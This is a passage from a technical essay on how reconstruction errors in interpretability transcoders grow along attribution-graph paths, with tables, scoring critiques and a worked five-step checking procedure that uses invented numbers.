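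Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in length, which is plausible. Suppose a perturbation is three times as long as the stream and at right angles to it. The original model rescales their sum to the usual length before the next attention or MLP part. The frozen version divides by the old length, so it passes on a vector about 3.2 times the usual length. Later layers can then respond too strongly, which makes the next perturbation even longer.

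The measured agreement also somewhat overstates how well the local replacement model matches the original in normal use, because the researchers froze the attention weights in the original model too. Normally, a perturbation can change what the model attends to, and the local replacement model leaves out this effect.

In the paper's case studies, suppressing a group of features usually had the expected effect. This seems to conflict with these results, but the case studies are a looser test. The researchers checked only whether the effect had the right direction, usually for several features at once. They also tried intervening at different layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their normal values.

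Some of the agreement is also automatic. If attention is frozen and feature A writes directly along the direction feature B reads, suppressing A has to reduce B. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative effects are those after B, where the change has to pass through the original model's own MLPs.

### Errors in attribution paths

Researchers use local replacement models mainly to build attribution graphs, which trace an output back through chains of features. The strength of each link is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a local derivative, which is how much the later feature's input changes per unit change in the earlier feature. Multiplying the derivatives along a chain estimates how a change at its start affects its end.

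Errors in the links therefore multiply too. The table shows the ratio of a path's estimated strength to its true strength when every link is 20% too weak or 20% too strong.

| Links in the path | Every link 20% too weak | Every link 20% too strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a five-link path is typically wrong by about 45%. A single link with the wrong sign reverses the sign of the whole path.

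Damping doesn't reduce errors in a path's strength. When a feature is 20% too active in a forward pass, later layers may counteract the excess. But the researcher calculates a path's strength afterwards, as a product, so no layer acts on it.

Damping can even make a path wrong. Suppose each of five MLPs removes 30% of some component, leaving 17% at the end. If the transcoders reproduce only half of this damping, the graph predicts that 44% remains. This is 2.6 times the true value, although each link is off by only about 21%.

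Transcoders may well miss some of the damping. In gated models, much of it comes from small contributions by thousands of nearly closed neurons, which about a hundred active features may not be able to imitate. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Shabalin and Piotrowski test this directly, but Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B. The agreement came mostly from features that closely match a single neuron. The other features help to reconstruct the MLP's output, but they matched its derivatives poorly.

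Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also show how losses multiply along a path. For a given prompt, the completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes. The replacement score counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes entirely.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
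| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness to the power of path length | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder are almost equally complete at each step. Nearly all the difference in replacement score can come from the longer paths, which have more chances to reach an error node. The path lengths and scores come from example graphs for two different prompts, so the close match is partly luck.

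Shorter paths can hide interactions between features. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. The Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides it.

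Ameisen and colleagues score the influence of a node in a way that also hides cancellation. They make all links positive, scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the products over all paths. With A as the matrix of scaled links, the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one feature adds 3 to a node's input and another subtracts 2, the net input is 1, but the features count as 60% and 40% of the influence. The score works for its purpose of deciding which nodes to keep, but it doesn't predict the size or sign of an effect.

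Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions therefore rank the effects fairly well, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right.

### A checking procedure

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher has replaced all 12 MLPs of a 12-layer model with transcoders, and the length of the residual stream vector stays about the same from layer to layer.

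1. **Measure the source error.** Run each transcoder on clean inputs, and divide the length of its error by the length of the residual stream. Suppose each transcoder's error is half as long as the MLP's output, and the output is 10% as long as the stream. The source error is then 5% per layer. With no growth or damping, 12 independent errors would add up to 17%, and 12 aligned errors to 60%. A bad sign at this stage is a high cosine between the errors of different layers, or a few tokens with errors far above the median.

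2. **Measure the gain along the actual error.** Add each layer's error to the original model, one layer at a time, and follow it to the end. Suppose the gain averages 0.95 per layer, and the errors that reach the end have a cosine of 0.1 with one another. The predicted total is then 19%. A gain above 1 is a warning, particularly if random vectors of the same length shrink, because the transcoders are then making mistakes in directions that the model amplifies.

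3. **Run the error-propagating test.** Replace all 12 MLPs and let the errors pass from layer to layer. Suppose the final error is 40% instead of the predicted 19%. An average gain of 1.08 would explain this, so the transcoders may be amplifying errors that the original MLPs would damp. To check, run the original MLPs on the corrupted inputs. If they amplify the errors too, the gains from step 2 were too low for errors of this size.

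Comparing the loss under all three protocols also helps locate the problem. The loss might rise by 0.02 on average when one layer is replaced, by 0.25 when all 12 are replaced and given clean inputs, and by 0.90 when errors propagate. The first two figures are consistent with errors adding up (12 × 0.02 = 0.24), so the problem lies in how the transcoders respond to corrupted inputs. A much higher loss with clean inputs than with propagating errors suggests that the transcoders have learned to compensate for one another.

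4. **Intervene.** Make the same change at one token in the original model and in the substitute, for example by adding the difference between two real activations at layer 3. Leave attention and normalization free in the original model, and let the change pass through all later layers. Tools such as *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package, can build attribution graphs with error nodes and set features to chosen values. Fix the layer and strength in advance. If the expected effect appears only at one particular layer or at several times the normal strength, the graph is at best a rough guide.

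5. **Compare the two changes at every later layer.** Let c be the cosine between them, and q the length of the substitute's change divided by the length of the original's. The earlier formula for relative error, √(1 + q² − 2qc), then gives the prediction's error relative to the true change. Predicting no change at all gives an error of 1, so any value above 1 is a failure.

Suppose c is 0.8 and q is 1 after one layer, which gives an error of 0.63, and c is 0.4 and q is 2.5 after eight layers, which gives an error of 2.3. The substitute is useful for predicting effects on the next layer, but worse than no prediction eight layers later. Even if the substitute's change had the right length, the error at eight layers would still be 1.1, because the direction is mostly wrong.
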